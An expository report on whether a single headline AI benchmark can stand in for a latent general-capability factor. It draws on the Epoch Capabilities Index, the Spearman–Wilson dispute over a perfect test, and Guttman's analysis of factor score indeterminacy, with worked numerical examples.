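# Whether a single headline benchmark can stand in for a latent AI capability factor

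## The factor model and the headline benchmark

Researchers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, scientific knowledge, computer use and much else, but their results are strongly correlated, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. Psychologists found the same pattern in school and intelligence tests early in the twentieth century. They developed factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the correlations by an unobserved variable that influences every score. For AI models, this variable is usually called general capability. Nobody can measure it directly, so anyone who wants to say how capable a model is needs a measurable substitute. This could be the score on a single prominent benchmark, called a *headline benchmark*, or an index that combines many benchmarks.

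According to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and declared the era of AGI (artificial general intelligence) on the strength of one headline benchmark score, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals an AI model has to work out by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports two results for the same model: 99.9% with a harness (the software around an AI model) that preserved its reasoning between requests, and 62.7% with the standard harness that ARC Prize uses for every developer. ARC Prize called this meaningful progress but did not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and closed goals and the real world does not.

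The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes the other route. Epoch AI, a research institute, computes it from 41 benchmarks. Few AI models have results on all of them, so the institute links the benchmarks through the AI models they share, much as an examination board can compare students who sat different papers. The calculation assumes that an AI model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

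expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the capability of the AI model, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α the benchmark's slope. An AI model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast scores rise around that point. In an example from Epoch AI, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. An AI model needs about 35 more index points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML (slope 0.08), but only about 13 on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of scores. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced the current version of the fit, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

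Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test, as a measure of a broad capability useful across many tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that no single number can fully capture what an AI model can do, but assumes one for simplicity. Figures in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* show the information this loses. GPT-6 Astra tops the ECI at 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but on the software engineering benchmarks alone, Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

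Other indices use weights that their makers fix in advance. Artificial Analysis (2026) weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability at a quarter each in its Intelligence Index v5. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra on that index by 58 to 57.

### The common factor model

Whether one benchmark can replace such an index depends on how each benchmark relates to the unobserved variable, and the factor model puts this into an equation. Take a *battery*, a set of p benchmarks analysed together, and standardise the scores so that each benchmark has mean 0 and variance 1 across the AI models. With one common factor, the score on benchmark i is

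xᵢ = λᵢf + eᵢ

The *common factor* f also has mean 0 and variance 1. λᵢ is the benchmark's *loading*, and eᵢ is its *unique part*. The model assumes that the unique parts do not correlate with the factor or with each other. Beauducel and Hilger (2014) state the general version, with any number of factors, in *Extending the debate between Spearman and Wilson 1929*.

The assumption that the unique parts are uncorrelated makes f an explanation of the overlap among benchmarks. Steiger, in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, illustrates this with house fires. The number of fire engines sent to a fire correlates with the damage done because larger fires bring more of both. Once an analyst controls for the size of the fire, the correlation disappears. Similarly, if f accounts for the overlap among benchmarks, then among AI models with the same value of f, a high score on one benchmark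 does not help predict the score on another.

With standardised scores and a single factor, the loading, λ, is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor. Its square is the *communality*, the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains, and the remainder, 1 − λ², is the *uniqueness*. A benchmark with a loading of .80 has a communality of .64 and a uniqueness of .36. Uniqueness covers whatever affects scores on this benchmark but no other in the battery, such as skills that only its tasks require, errors in the answer key, and luck in a particular run. Differences in harness can also contribute to it. Constantin notes that the widely repeated comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% used results from different harnesses.

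A *salient loading* is one large enough for the benchmark to count as an indicator of the factor. The cut-off is a convention. Exploratory studies often accept .40, while a stricter rule requires .70, at which the factor explains about half of the variance in the benchmark's scores.

The model has a simple consequence for the correlations, which are all that an analyst can observe. Multiply out the scores of two benchmarks and take the average over AI models. Every term that contains a unique part averages to zero, the variance of f is 1, and what remains is

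correlation of xᵢ and xⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

Under the factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. If three benchmarks load .90, .80 and .70 on the factor, their correlations are .90 × .80 = .72, .90 × .70 = .63 and .80 × .70 = .56.

An analyst can also run the calculation backwards, estimating the loadings from the correlations without observing the factor. Multiplying the two correlations that involve the .90 benchmark and dividing by the one that does not gives .72 × .63 / .56 = .81, whose square root is the loading, .90. Two benchmarks are not enough, because many pairs of loadings have the same product. Three are just enough to determine the loadings but leave almost no way to test the model. Four benchmarks give six correlations and only four loadings to estimate, so the analyst can test whether a single factor fits.

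The ECI closely resembles this model. If s is the expected score, the formula above becomes ln(s / (1 − s)) = αC − αD, which is linear in capability, and the slope α corresponds to the loading. The S-shaped curve is an assumption, though, and it determines how far apart two AI models lie on the index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that other curves fit benchmark data equally well and would space the AI models differently. The order of the AI models is much more reliable than the distances between them.

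### Factor scores and what replaces them

The *factor score* of an AI model is its value of f. Analysts can work out the loadings from correlations, but not the factor scores. Even with unlimited data, many different sets of factor scores fit the same factor model equally well, a problem called *factor score indeterminacy*. In practice, analysts use a *factor score predictor*, which is anything computed from the observed scores to stand in for the factor score. It can be a *composite*, which is a weighted sum of several benchmarks, or a *single indicator*, which is one benchmark used alone. The natural choice for a single indicator is the benchmark with the highest loading. The ECI belongs with the composites because it pools many benchmarks for the same purpose, although its curve means it is not strictly a weighted sum.

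Regression gives the weights that maximize a composite's correlation with the factor. With one factor, each benchmark's weight should be proportional to λ / (1 − λ²), its loading divided by its uniqueness. For the three benchmarks above, this comes to 4.74, 2.22 and 1.37. The benchmark with a loading of .90 counts for about three and a half times as much as the one with .70 because it reflects more of the factor and less of anything else. When all loadings are equal, the weights are equal too, and the best composite is the plain sum of the scores. Multiplying that sum by a positive constant doesn't change its correlation with the factor.

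Equal loadings therefore keep the examples simple. The examples throughout use two invented batteries, one weak and one strong. All figures for them are this report's own calculations from the formulas above, not measurements.

| | Battery A | Battery B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of benchmarks (p) | 6 | 12 |
| Loading of each benchmark | .40 | .85 |
| Communality | .16 | .7225 |
| Uniqueness | .84 | .2775 |
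| Correlation between any two benchmarks | .16 | .7225 |

The last row equals the communality because, with equal loadings, the product of two loadings is the square of one. In battery A, an AI model's result on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its result on another. Battery B looks more like published AI results. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between benchmarks is .73, which would correspond to loadings of about .85 if all were equal. According to the same page, some of this correlation comes from the choice of AI models. When a comparison spans many years of releases, old models do badly on almost every benchmark and new ones do well, which alone raises the correlations.

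### Why a principal component is not a factor

Many analyses of AI benchmarks use principal component analysis instead of factor analysis, and readers easily confuse the two. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their total variance as possible. That total includes variance unique to each benchmark, whereas a common factor has to explain only the variance the benchmarks share. Beauducel and Hilger describe the difference using the correlation matrix, the table of every benchmark's correlation with every other, which has each benchmark's own variance on the diagonal. Components best reproduce the whole table, while factors reproduce the entries off the diagonal.

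When the loadings are equal, the first component is again the plain sum of the benchmarks, and its share of the total variance is λ² + (1 − λ²)/p. The second term is unique variance, which is included because each benchmark is part of the sum and so correlates with it partly by correlating with itself. In battery A, the component accounts for 30% of the variance, nearly twice the 16% that the factor explains. In battery B, the figures are 74.6% and 72.25%, so the distinction between component and factor hardly matters. Even six uncorrelated benchmarks would yield a component with a sixth of the variance, although they would have no common factor.

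Naming a component after a capability therefore calls for some caution. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the ECI. The first component captured about half of the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks, and Epoch AI interprets it as general capability. A common factor would explain somewhat less of the variance than this component does, but the difference is small when there are many benchmarks. With twenty equally loading benchmarks, for instance, a component share of 50% would correspond to a communality of about 47%.

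Steiger, who sets out the case for both methods, doubts that the factor has much of an advantage. Its defenders value it because it goes beyond the observed tests. Steiger answers that the part beyond the tests is arbitrary, and that whatever an analyst really knows about a factor is a weighted sum of the scores. This is a fair point about factor scores, but it does not apply to the loadings, which differ greatly between the two methods in a battery like A.

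### Three meanings of "stand in for"

One way a headline benchmark could stand in for the common factor is by ranking AI models in the same order as their factor scores. This matters to a buyer choosing between two AI models, or to a newspaper reporting which one leads. The usual measure is the correlation between the predictor and the factor, which for a single indicator is its loading. If scores and factor follow a joint normal distribution, a benchmark from battery A puts two randomly chosen AI models in the right order about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For a benchmark from battery B, the figure is about 82%.

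Another concern is whether the headline benchmark accounts for the correlations among the other benchmarks, since the factor was assumed in order to explain them. Beauducel and Hilger call this *structural similarity*. To check it, we treat the headline benchmark as if it were the factor. For each pair of other benchmarks, we multiply their two correlations with the headline benchmark and compare the product with the correlation that the factor implies. The closer the products are to the implied correlations across all pairs, the better the headline benchmark explains the correlations in the factor's place. This check does not test whether any individual AI model has received the right score.

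In the remaining sense, a headline benchmark stands in for the factor if it predicts how an AI model will do on some other benchmark. Ho and colleagues tested prediction with the time horizon, a measure of how long a task takes a human when an AI model can complete it at a given success rate. Their capability estimate predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of .85 (the share of variance predicted), against a median of .62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. The comparison favours the capability estimate, but the individual benchmarks shared fewer AI models with the time horizon data, and one of them, FrontierMath, reached .97 on about ten models.

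Even someone who knew the true factor scores could predict only the target benchmark's communality, the share of its variance that the factor explains. That share is 16% in battery A and 72% in battery B. One benchmark would predict less of another's variance, under 3% in battery A and about 52% in battery B. These figures also assume that the target depends on the same factor. Steiger thinks that tests added later will almost certainly not fit the factors found earlier. If so, a benchmark that stands in well for the current factor could still predict future benchmarks poorly.

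A predictor that correlated perfectly with the factor would make these distinctions unnecessary. It would rank AI models correctly, reproduce the correlations exactly and predict as well as the factor can. Beauducel and Hilger point out that with any lower correlation, the predictor that is best by one criterion may not be best by another.

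## Spearman's perfect test and Wilson's reply

In 1928 the American mathematician Edwin B. Wilson showed that Charles Spearman's theory of intelligence did not determine anyone's score on its central factor. Spearman, an English psychologist, responded in 1929 by proposing to add one perfect test to the battery, which would give a predictor that correlates perfectly with the factor. Wilson replied at once that a perfect test would make the factor unnecessary.

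### The general factor in 1927

Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, divided every test score into a general factor, which he called g, and a factor specific to that test. This is the one-factor model in older language: g is the common factor, and the specific factor is the unique part. His evidence was a pattern in the correlations. For any four tests a, b, p and q, he expected that

r(a,p) × r(b,q) − r(a,q) × r(b,p) = 0

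The left side is the *tetrad difference*. It is zero whenever the correlations are products of loadings, because both terms then contain the same four loadings. Spearman illustrated the rule with invented correlations among five tests:

| | Opposites | Completion | Memory | Discrimination | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | – | .80 | .60 | .30 | .30 |
| Completion | .80 | – | .48 | .24 | .24 |
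| Memory | .60 | .48 | – | .18 | .18 |
| Discrimination | .30 | .24 | .18 | – | .09 |
| Cancellation | .30 | .24 | .18 | .09 | – |

If a is Opposites, b is Discrimination, p is Completion and q is Cancellation, the difference is .80 × .09 − .30 × .24 = 0. Every other choice of four tests also gives zero.

Spearman argued that every score in a table divides into g and a specific factor if, and only if, the equation holds throughout the table. He defined g "by site rather than by nature", as whatever the tests have in common, and compared this to betting on a card by pointing to its back. He left the question of whether g should be called intelligence to later research, though his own favoured hypothesis was that g was a kind of mental energy.

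Saying where the general factor appears in a score identifies it only if just one factor fits that place. Spearman asserts in his appendix that a score divides into a general factor and mutually independent specific factors "in one way only", and he credits the proof to J. C. Garnett.

Two pages earlier, however, he gives a construction that is hard to reconcile with this. To show that g exists for any finite number of tests, he constructs it as a weighted sum of the test scores plus a multiple of an extra variable that is uncorrelated with all the tests. Since the tests carry no information about this extra variable, many different variables could be used.

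In an example from the same appendix, Spearman works through five tests, including mathematical judgment and spelling, with loadings between .40 and .70. According to the book's errata, their best weighted sum correlates .866 with g. This sum accounts for .75 of g's variance (.866 squared), so the extra variable must account for the remaining quarter. For a person one standard deviation above the mean on that variable, it adds half a standard deviation to g, or subtracts half if we reverse the variable's sign. Both versions of g have the same correlations with all five tests and leave the specific factors independent, but this person's g differs by one standard deviation between them.

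### Wilson's objection

Wilson reviewed the book in *Science* in 1928 and published "On hierarchical correlation systems" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* the same year. Correlations that satisfy Spearman's equation are usually called "hierarchical". Wilson showed that more than one variable could serve as g.

Despite this objection, the claim of uniqueness is correct for the loadings, which the correlations determine apart from a reversal of all their signs. But the claim fails for individual people's scores. This was a serious problem for Spearman, who recommended his theory to testers partly because it would let them measure each person's g and so learn something about nearly all of that person's abilities.

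Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, explains that the difficulty arises because there are more factors than tests. With five tests, each person has six unknowns (g and five specific factors) but only five scores. A sixth ordinary test adds a score but also another specific factor, so there is always one more unknown than there are scores. More tests can improve the estimate of g, but only an infinite number would make it exact.

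Godfrey Thomson, a psychologist at Edinburgh, was a long-time opponent of Spearman. In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) writes that nearly all the attacks in their dispute came from Thomson and his supporters. But the counting argument follows from Spearman's own equations, so it does not depend on Thomson's views about intelligence.

### One perfect test

Spearman answered Wilson in a short note, "The uniqueness of 'g'", in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*. According to Beauducel and Hilger, he proposed to remove the indeterminacy by adding a single test with perfect communality, meaning a loading of 1 and a uniqueness of 0. The argument runs as follows.

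1. An ordinary test adds one score and one new specific factor, so no finite number of ordinary tests determines g.
2. A test with a communality of 1 has no specific factor. It adds a score without adding an unknown.
3. In standardised form its equation is x = f, so a person's score on the test is that person's g.
4. Such a test exists, and it belongs to the same battery as the others, which means that its correlations with them also satisfy the tetrad equation.

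The first three steps follow from the factor model, and only the fourth is a claim about the world. Thomson states that for a perfect test, which he calls a test of "pure g", the product of its correlations with any two other tests must equal the correlation between those two tests.

Spearman's invented table of 1927 happens to contain a test that meets this condition, Opposites. It correlates .80 with Completion and .60 with Memory, and the product, .48, is exactly the correlation between Completion and Memory. The same holds for the other pairs. The method for recovering a loading from three correlations gives .80 × .60 / .48 = 1 for Opposites.

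With a perfect test, there would also be no need to choose between a single indicator and a composite, because the best composite would be that test. A test with loading λ has weight λ / (1 − λ²) in the best composite, which grows without limit as λ approaches 1, so the other tests drop out. Beauducel and Hilger prove that in this limit the usual composites reproduce the correlations exactly as the factor does. They also ask when an imperfect test can do this better than a composite, which neither Spearman nor Wilson had asked.

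Spearman generally opposed relying on a single test. In *The Abilities of Man* he harshly criticizes testers who treat one test as if it were g. He points out that if a test correlates .50 with g, a score taken at face value puts people twice as far from the average as it should. Even after correcting for this, the error is 87% as large as that of a pure guess. The same formula gives 92% for one benchmark from battery A and 53% for one from battery B. Spearman advised using several diverse tests and weighting each according to its correlation with g. The 1929 proposal makes an exception for a test with no specific factor.

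### Throwing away the scaffolding

Wilson's comments directly followed Spearman's note in the same volume. He wrote that if there were such a test, "we may throw away all our scaffolding" and identify the test with the factor.

Spearman's table illustrates Wilson's reply. If the score on Opposites replaces g in the theory, the general factor is just another name for the result of one test. Each of the six correlations among the other four tests is still the product of the two tests' correlations with Opposites, and nobody's score changes.

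Wilson is plainly right about the scores. But Spearman could answer that the other tests are needed to identify the perfect test, even if they are not needed to measure people afterwards. An analyst could declare any of the five tests to be g, but only Opposites accounts for the correlations among the rest. This answer is a reasonable defence of factor analysis as a way of finding a good test. It does not support the idea that g is something over and above the tests, because any statement about a person's g would be equally true of that person's score on Opposites.

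The result is a dilemma. A perfect test makes the factor redundant, and an imperfect one leaves it undetermined.

Unlike redundancy, which is all or nothing, indeterminacy comes in degrees. A test with a loading of .95 leaves just under 10% of the factor's variance unexplained, even when used alone. Someone who wants only a good approximation can accept that, but Spearman could not, because he had defined g as the one thing to be found in a certain place.

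Thomson describes a possible way out that needs no perfect test. Suppose two tests have different loadings but share one and the same specific factor, s. In his example they are

x₂ = .8g + .6s

x₅ = .4g + .917s

These are two equations in two unknowns, so eliminating s gives g exactly, with g = 1.86x₂ − 1.22x₅ after rounding the coefficients. Neither test alone is a particularly good measure of g, but together they do better than the batteries of five tests in the same example, whose best estimates correlate .92 and .90 with g.

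The method is fragile because a small measurement error removes its advantage. The two tests should correlate .870 with each other, and if measurement error reduces this to .847, the pair is no better than the better of the two batteries. Both tests would need a reliability (the correlation between repeated measurements) of about .98 to stay above that level. Thomson thought such a pair about as unlikely as a test of pure g. Wilson's reply would still apply to such a pair, because g would be a weighted difference between two observed scores and the analyst could again do without the factor.

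### How anyone could know that a test is perfect

When Thomson wrote, nobody had found a test of pure g for the best-known battery of the time, nineteen tests assembled by Brown and Stephenson. Thomson mentions a group of visual perception tests that another psychologist had already called a pure measure of g, but their loadings were only .757, .701 and .736, so about half of their variance was specific. They were pure only in the sense that they did not require verbal ability, an influence psychologists already knew about. A test with perfect communality would have no specific variance from any source.

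Even an estimated loading of 1 would not settle the matter. A communality cannot exceed 1, but the formula for estimating it gives a larger number whenever the product of a test's correlations with two others exceeds the correlation between those two. Statisticians call this a *Heywood case*, after H. B. Heywood, who pointed out the possibility in 1931. Thomson uses the name for values above 1, and later writers often include a value of exactly 1. A Heywood case is often an artefact of a small sample or of a factor model that does not fit.

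A perfect test has a communality of 1, the highest possible value, so a small error in one correlation can push the estimate above the limit. Suppose the correlations in Spearman's table were true of a whole population, and a researcher then tested fifty people. Suppose also that the correlations of Opposites with Completion and Memory stayed at .80 and .60, and only the correlation between Completion and Memory varied by chance. An error of one standard error would lower that correlation from .48 to .36 or raise it to .58. At .36, the estimated communality of Opposites is 1.33, which is impossible. At .58, it is .82, which would lead the researcher to reject a test that is in fact perfect.

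Having many tests and few people in a study is a further reason for suspicion. Thomson shows that if the number of tests that fit the one-factor pattern perfectly reaches the number of people, one of the tests must be a Heywood case, even if g were real. He concludes that an apparent test of pure g is probably a coincidence unless the people far outnumber the tests. The same warning applies to benchmarks, where AI models take the place of people and few models have a complete set of results.

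Repeating a test can show that it is imperfect. Random error is part of a test's unique variance, so a test that gives different rankings on two occasions cannot have a communality of 1. Consistent rankings are only weak evidence that a test is perfect, because a skill that only that test requires can be just as stable as g.

Unlimited data would remove these estimation problems, but communality would still depend on the battery. According to Thomson, almost any three tests define their own g, provided their correlations are all positive and none is smaller than the product of the other two. Two batteries that share only two tests will generally define different g's. Both are mathematically sound, so a psychologist has to decide on other grounds which one should count as a factor.

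Suppose, for example, that a researcher removes Opposites from Spearman's table and groups it with two new tests, and that all three correlate .50 with one another. The communality of Opposites in this battery is .50 × .50 / .50 = .50, whereas in Spearman's table it was 1. Both figures are correct, and the test has not changed. Opposites measures the g of Spearman's battery perfectly, but only half of its variance is explained by the g of the new one.

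Spearman recognised part of this. He wrote that any element of a specific factor becomes a *group factor*, one shared by some but not all of the tests, once the battery includes another test that contains it. What counts as specific therefore depends on the other tests in the battery, which weakens the fourth step of his 1929 argument. A researcher could at best establish that a test was perfect for one battery, and would have to check again whenever someone added a test.

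### Whether psychologists forgot the objection

Spearman published again on the uniqueness of g in 1933 and 1934, and several mathematicians and psychologists took up the problem in the same decade. Steiger (1979), in *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930's and the 1970's*, argues that this literature was then "somehow lost or forgotten" as psychologists developed methods with several factors. He finds that the arguments closely resembled the old ones when the issue returned in the 1970s. On his account, which he repeated in 1996, a serious objection was forgotten before anyone had answered it.

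Lovie and Lovie, in "The cold equations" (1995), used unpublished letters and reached a different account of the exchange between Spearman and Wilson. Printed sources also suggest that the objection was not entirely forgotten. The fifth edition of Thomson's textbook (1951) still states that a battery can only estimate g, not measure it exactly, except with a test of pure g or an infinite number of tests. Students who used the book could have learned about the problem. But one British textbook is weak evidence about psychologists in general, and it is compatible with Steiger's view that methods with several factors became popular without attention to the problem.

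### A benchmark that is general capability

If a headline benchmark measures general capability itself, and not just something correlated with it, then its loading in the factor model is 1. This can be tested, because results on any two other benchmarks should then be uncorrelated among AI models with the same headline score.

If the claim passed that test, Wilson's reply would apply. An index such as the ECI could add nothing to the measurement of the factor, and "general capability" would be another name for the headline score. People who use the phrase usually mean more than that. GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3, which differ only because of the harness, would have to mean that a single AI model has two different levels of general capability. A defender could, without contradiction, count only scores from the standard harness, but the perfect measure would then be the benchmark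 together with that harness, and the loading might not still be 1 with a different one.

If the loading is below 1, the benchmark has a unique part, and two AI models with the same headline score can differ in general capability. Other benchmarks then add information, although no finite number of them will determine the factor exactly unless one is a perfect measure or, as in Thomson's pair, their unique parts cancel. The loading also depends on which benchmarks are in the battery, so a developer who showed that one benchmark perfectly measures what today's benchmarks share would have to show it again after a new benchmark came out.

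## Why factor scores are indeterminate, and by how much

Unless some benchmark in the battery has a loading of 1, many different variables can serve as the common factor, as Wilson showed in 1928. This matters little in a strong battery, where those variables are nearly identical, but it matters more in a weak one, where they can be almost unrelated. The loadings are enough to calculate how much the variables can differ.

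### Other reasons to doubt a capability score

Factor score indeterminacy is different from sampling error, which arises because analysts estimate loadings from a limited number of cases. Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, uses an example of four tests whose true loadings are .80, .60, .50 and .40. The estimates from 3,000 simulated observations were .79, .59, .52 and .41. Unlimited data would make these estimates exact but leave the factor scores as indeterminate as before. The same applies to benchmark data, because each additional AI model adds an unknown factor score along with its benchmark scores.

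Rotation is a separate problem that arises only with two or more factors. One analyst might call the two factors in a battery "mathematics" and "coding", while another describes the same results as general capability plus a leaning towards one of the two subjects. Both accounts fit equally well, because each pair of factors consists of weighted sums of the other pair. Rotation changes the AI models' coordinates but keeps their positions relative to one another, which replacing a factor with one of its rivals does not. Steiger complains that supporters of factor analysis usually leave out at least one of its indeterminacy problems or hide it behind misleading clichés.

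Indeterminacy is a bigger problem than the arbitrary units of a capability scale. Rival factors can rank the same AI models differently, while changing the units of the ECI or stretching one part of its scale would leave the models in the same order.

### One unknown too many

Thomson's counting argument also applies to benchmarks. In battery A, each AI model has six scores but seven unknowns, which are its factor score and six unique parts. If an AI model scores one standard deviation above average on every benchmark, its factor score could be 0, with each unique part equal to 1. Its factor score could also be 2, in which case the factor contributes .40 × 2 = .80 to each score and each unique part is .20. Any other factor score can also satisfy all six equations, with different unique parts.

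The equations for a single AI model therefore don't rule out any factor score for that model. The restrictions apply across the whole group of AI models, where the factor must have a variance of 1 and the seven unknowns must be uncorrelated.

These restrictions still do not determine the factor. Johnson points out that weighted sums of the six observed scores can supply at most six uncorrelated variables, one fewer than the seven required. So no weighted sum of the benchmarks, not even the best composite, can be the common factor. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, gives the general rule that p benchmarks and m common factors require p + m dimensions, while the scores have only p.

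### How to build a rival factor

Since the scores alone cannot supply a common factor, an analyst has to add something to them, as Spearman did when he constructed g. Louis Guttman published the general method in 1955. With one factor, it starts from the sum

S = Σ λᵢ² / (1 − λᵢ²)

Each benchmark adds its communality divided by its uniqueness, so S grows with the number of benchmarks and with the size of their loadings. The best linear predictor of the factor, written f̂, is

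f̂ = [1 / (1 + S)] × Σ λᵢxᵢ / (1 − λᵢ²)

Its correlation with the factor is the *determinacy coefficient*, ρ, and

ρ² = S / (1 + S)

In battery A, S is 1.14 and ρ is .73. In battery B, S is 31.2 and ρ is .98.

The variance of f̂ is also ρ², which is less than the variance of 1 that a common factor needs. To make up the difference, take any variable s that has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with every benchmark in the battery. Then

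f = f̂ + √(1 − ρ²) × s

has all the properties of a common factor. Its first part is determinate, because anyone with the scores and the loadings can compute it. The second part is arbitrary. A list of random numbers, one for each AI model, would do for s as long as it was uncorrelated with the scores.

For battery A, the formula becomes

f = .222 × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₆) + .683s

We can check that this works. Each benchmark has a covariance of 1 with itself and .16 with each of the other five, so its covariance with the sum is 1.8. Multiplying this by .222 gives .40, the correct loading, and s adds nothing because it is uncorrelated with the benchmark. Subtracting .40f from each benchmark leaves its unique part. For any two benchmarks, the covariance of the unique parts is .16 − .16 − .16 + .16 = 0, as the factor model requires.

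The same check works for any variable that has a variance of 1 and correlates .40 with each of the six benchmarks, because the factor model has no other requirements.

Reversing the sign of s produces another factor that fits equally well. In the following example, f′ uses s and f″ uses −s.

| | Sum of the six scores | f̂ | s | f′ | f″ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model 1 | 3 | .67 | 1 | 1.35 | −.02 |
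| AI model 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −.68 | .68 |

AI model 1 is about two standard deviations ahead on f′ and 0.70 behind on f″, even though the benchmark scores and loadings are the same in both cases.

### How different rival factors can be

All the rival factors for a battery share the same f̂ and differ only in the arbitrary part. The two factors f′ and f″ are as different as possible, because their arbitrary parts are exact opposites. The shared part contributes ρ² to their correlation and the opposed parts subtract 1 − ρ², which gives Guttman's minimum correlation:

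ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

For battery A the minimum is .07, and for battery B it is .94. If all the variables are normally distributed, the two most different factors for battery A put a random pair of AI models in the same order 52% of the time, which is hardly better than chance. For battery B, the figure is 89%.

Peeters pictures the rivals as lines on the surface of a cone, with the best composite running down the middle. The correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their lines. In battery A, each rival is 43° from the composite, so rivals on opposite sides of the cone are 86° apart, close to the 90° that represents no correlation. Battery B's cone is much narrower, with opposite rivals only 20° apart.

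The minimum falls to zero when ρ is .707, which many researchers would consider a fairly strong correlation. Ward shows in *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory* that two tests with equal loadings reach this point if they correlate 1/3 with each other. Johnson's four tests have a ρ of .86 and a minimum of .48, so one factor that fits them might still predict only 23% of the variance of another.

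Johnson also gives a more alarming illustration, but its values of ρ are more typical of one test used alone than of a whole battery, which is what ρ describes. Many correlations in intelligence research lie between .30 and .60, and if ρ were in that range, the minimum would be between −.82 and −.28. However, ρ is normally higher than the correlations between individual tests. In battery A, any two benchmarks correlate only .16, yet ρ is .73.

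The table shows how quickly the minimum rises as benchmarks are added to a battery. The figures are this report's own calculations for batteries in which all benchmarks have equal loadings.

| Number of benchmarks | Loading .40 | Loading .70 | Loading .85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −.68 | −.02 | .45 |
| 3 | −.27 | .48 | .77 |
| 6 | .07 | .70 | .88 |
| 12 | .39 | .84 | .94 |
| 50 | .81 | .96 | .98 |
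| 100 | .90 | .98 | .99 |

An analyst needs eight benchmarks with loadings of .85, or a hundred with loadings of .40, to guarantee that any two rival factors correlate at least .90. This makes general advice about test length hard to apply. Ward recommends at least six to eight items for a reliable scale, and more if possible. Battery A meets the lower limit, but its rival factors can still be almost uncorrelated.

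### Why a headline benchmark cannot settle the matter

Even a good headline benchmark cannot show which of the rival factors is the right one, because every rival must reproduce the loadings and therefore has the same correlation with the benchmark. In battery B, a headline benchmark correlates .85 with every possible factor.

A composite has the same limitation, because the best composite of battery B correlates .98 with every rival. Its advantage is that any two variables that correlate that highly with it must also correlate highly with each other.

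Someone who sees only the headline score, without results from the other eleven benchmarks, has much less information about the factor, even if they know from earlier research that the loading is .85. Two possible factors that both correlate .85 with the headline score may correlate as little as 2 × .85² − 1 = .445 with each other. With a loading of .40 the minimum is −.68, so AI models that are high on one possible factor could generally be low on another. A loading has to be above .707 to exclude uncorrelated factors, and even the strict cut-off for a salient loading, .70, is slightly too low.

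### Two perfect benchmarks that disagree

A thought experiment illustrates the minimum of .07 for battery A. Suppose AI models differ in how readily they answer when they are unsure, and this tendency is uncorrelated with all six benchmarks. Two developers each publish a new benchmark that covers the same skills as battery A. Benchmark Y gives credit for lucky guesses, while benchmark Z deducts points for wrong answers. The tendency to guess raises scores on Y and lowers them on Z by the same amount. In the notation above, Y measures f′ and Z measures f″.

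The first developer adds Y to battery A and fits a factor model to the seven benchmarks. Y correlates .40 with each of the original six, which correlate .16 with one another. Y's estimated communality is therefore .40 × .40 / .16 = 1, so its loading is 1. One factor fits exactly, and Y appears to be the perfect test that Spearman had hoped for.

The second developer does the same with Z and gets the same result. Both developers can correctly report that their benchmark has a loading of 1 on the common factor of an established battery. But Y and Z correlate only .07, and the two AI models in the earlier example rank in opposite orders on them.

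Neither developer has made a mistake. Adding a perfect test does determine the factor, but Mulaik and McDonald point out in *The Effect of Additional Variables on Factor Indeterminacy* that such determinate solutions are not unique. The conflict appears only if someone puts Y and Z in the same battery. Two benchmarks that both load 1 on the same factor would have to correlate perfectly, and Y and Z do not, so a single factor no longer fits.

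Y and Z are an extreme case because the same tendency affects their scores in opposite ways. If each instead depended on its own extra skill, unrelated to the other's, the benchmarks would correlate ρ², or .53. That is still low for two supposedly perfect measures of the same thing. In battery B, even the extreme case would give a correlation of .94, so the developers' results would differ little.

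### Treating the factor score as an unknown quantity

The statistician David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that indeterminacy is ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved quantity. On this view, each AI model has one unknown factor score, and the benchmark results make some values more probable than others. The right response is then to report the score's probability distribution given those results, which Bayesian statisticians call the *posterior distribution*.

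If the factor and the unique parts are normally distributed, the posterior distribution of an AI model's factor score is also normal, with mean f̂ and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). For an AI model that is one standard deviation above average on every benchmark, there is a 95% probability that the factor score lies between −.01 and 2.67 in battery A, and between .79 and 1.49 in battery B. If an index printed these intervals, readers could at least see when a battery was too weak to separate two AI models.

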